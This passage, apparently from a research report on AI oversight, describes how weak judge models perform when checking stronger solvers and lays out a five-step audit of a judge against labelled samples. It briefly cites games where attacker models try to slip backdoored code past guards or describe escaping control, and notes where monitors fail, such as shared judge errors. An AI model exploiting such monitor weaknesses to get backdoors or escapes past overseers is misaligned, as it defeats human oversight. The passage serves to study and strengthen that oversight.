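The percentages are rough projections from fitted lines. In the Backdoor Code games that the researchers ran, even the strongest attackers rarely beat the weakest guards much more than half the time. In Wargames, the models only described what they would do, and another model decided whether the escape succeeded. The games use old models and do not predict how often oversight of a real system would fail. They are better evidence that the effect of a capability gap depends heavily on the task.

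### An audit before relying on a weak judge

An overseer can check whether a particular judge is good enough for a particular solver by testing them together on a small labelled sample. Iyengar used such samples to decide how many answers to draw, from which solvers, and how strictly to judge them. The resulting plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short of it in some setting. In one case, where an AI agent had only one attempt at each software problem, using a judge to screen its fixes reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct fixes and there was nothing to replace them.

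An audit of a weak judge could go as follows:

1. Collect answers from the solver that the judge will oversee, on the kinds of questions it will face, and get true labels for them.
2. Have the judge answer each question before it sees the solver's answer. Calculate its true positive and true negative rates separately for the questions it got wrong.
3. Reword some answers, vary their polish and add near-miss wrong answers, to see what the verdicts depend on.
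4. Test the intended use. For measuring, calculate *r*² and the number of labels the judge saves. For choosing answers, calculate precision with the number of attempts the solver will have. For training, do a short run and label a fresh sample of the trained model's answers.
5. Repeat the audit whenever the solver or the type of question changes, and at intervals during training.

The second step matters most when an overseer judges questions it cannot answer itself, because its average accuracy can be good even if its verdicts on those questions are no better than chance.

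The audit needs more expert labels as the solver improves. Estimating a true negative rate to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 wrong answers. To find that many, experts have to label about 200 answers if the solver is wrong half the time, and about 2,000 if it is wrong 5% of the time.

A developer can't complete the audit if nobody can supply true labels. A judge that doubles the value of each label doesn't help if there are no labels. Agreement among several judges can't replace them, because judges that share a mistake will agree on it.

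Some partial checks remain. If the judge accepts two incompatible answers, at least one verdict is wrong. An overseer can also plant known errors in answers, though a stronger solver may make errors that nobody thought to plant. Some answers, such as forecasts and predicted results of experiments, can later be checked against what happened, but perhaps only after the overseer has acted on them.

The remaining option is to run the audit on easier questions that experts can label and assume the results carry over to harder ones. That assumption is risky, because Singh and colleagues' judges lost up to ten points even on new questions from the same collection.
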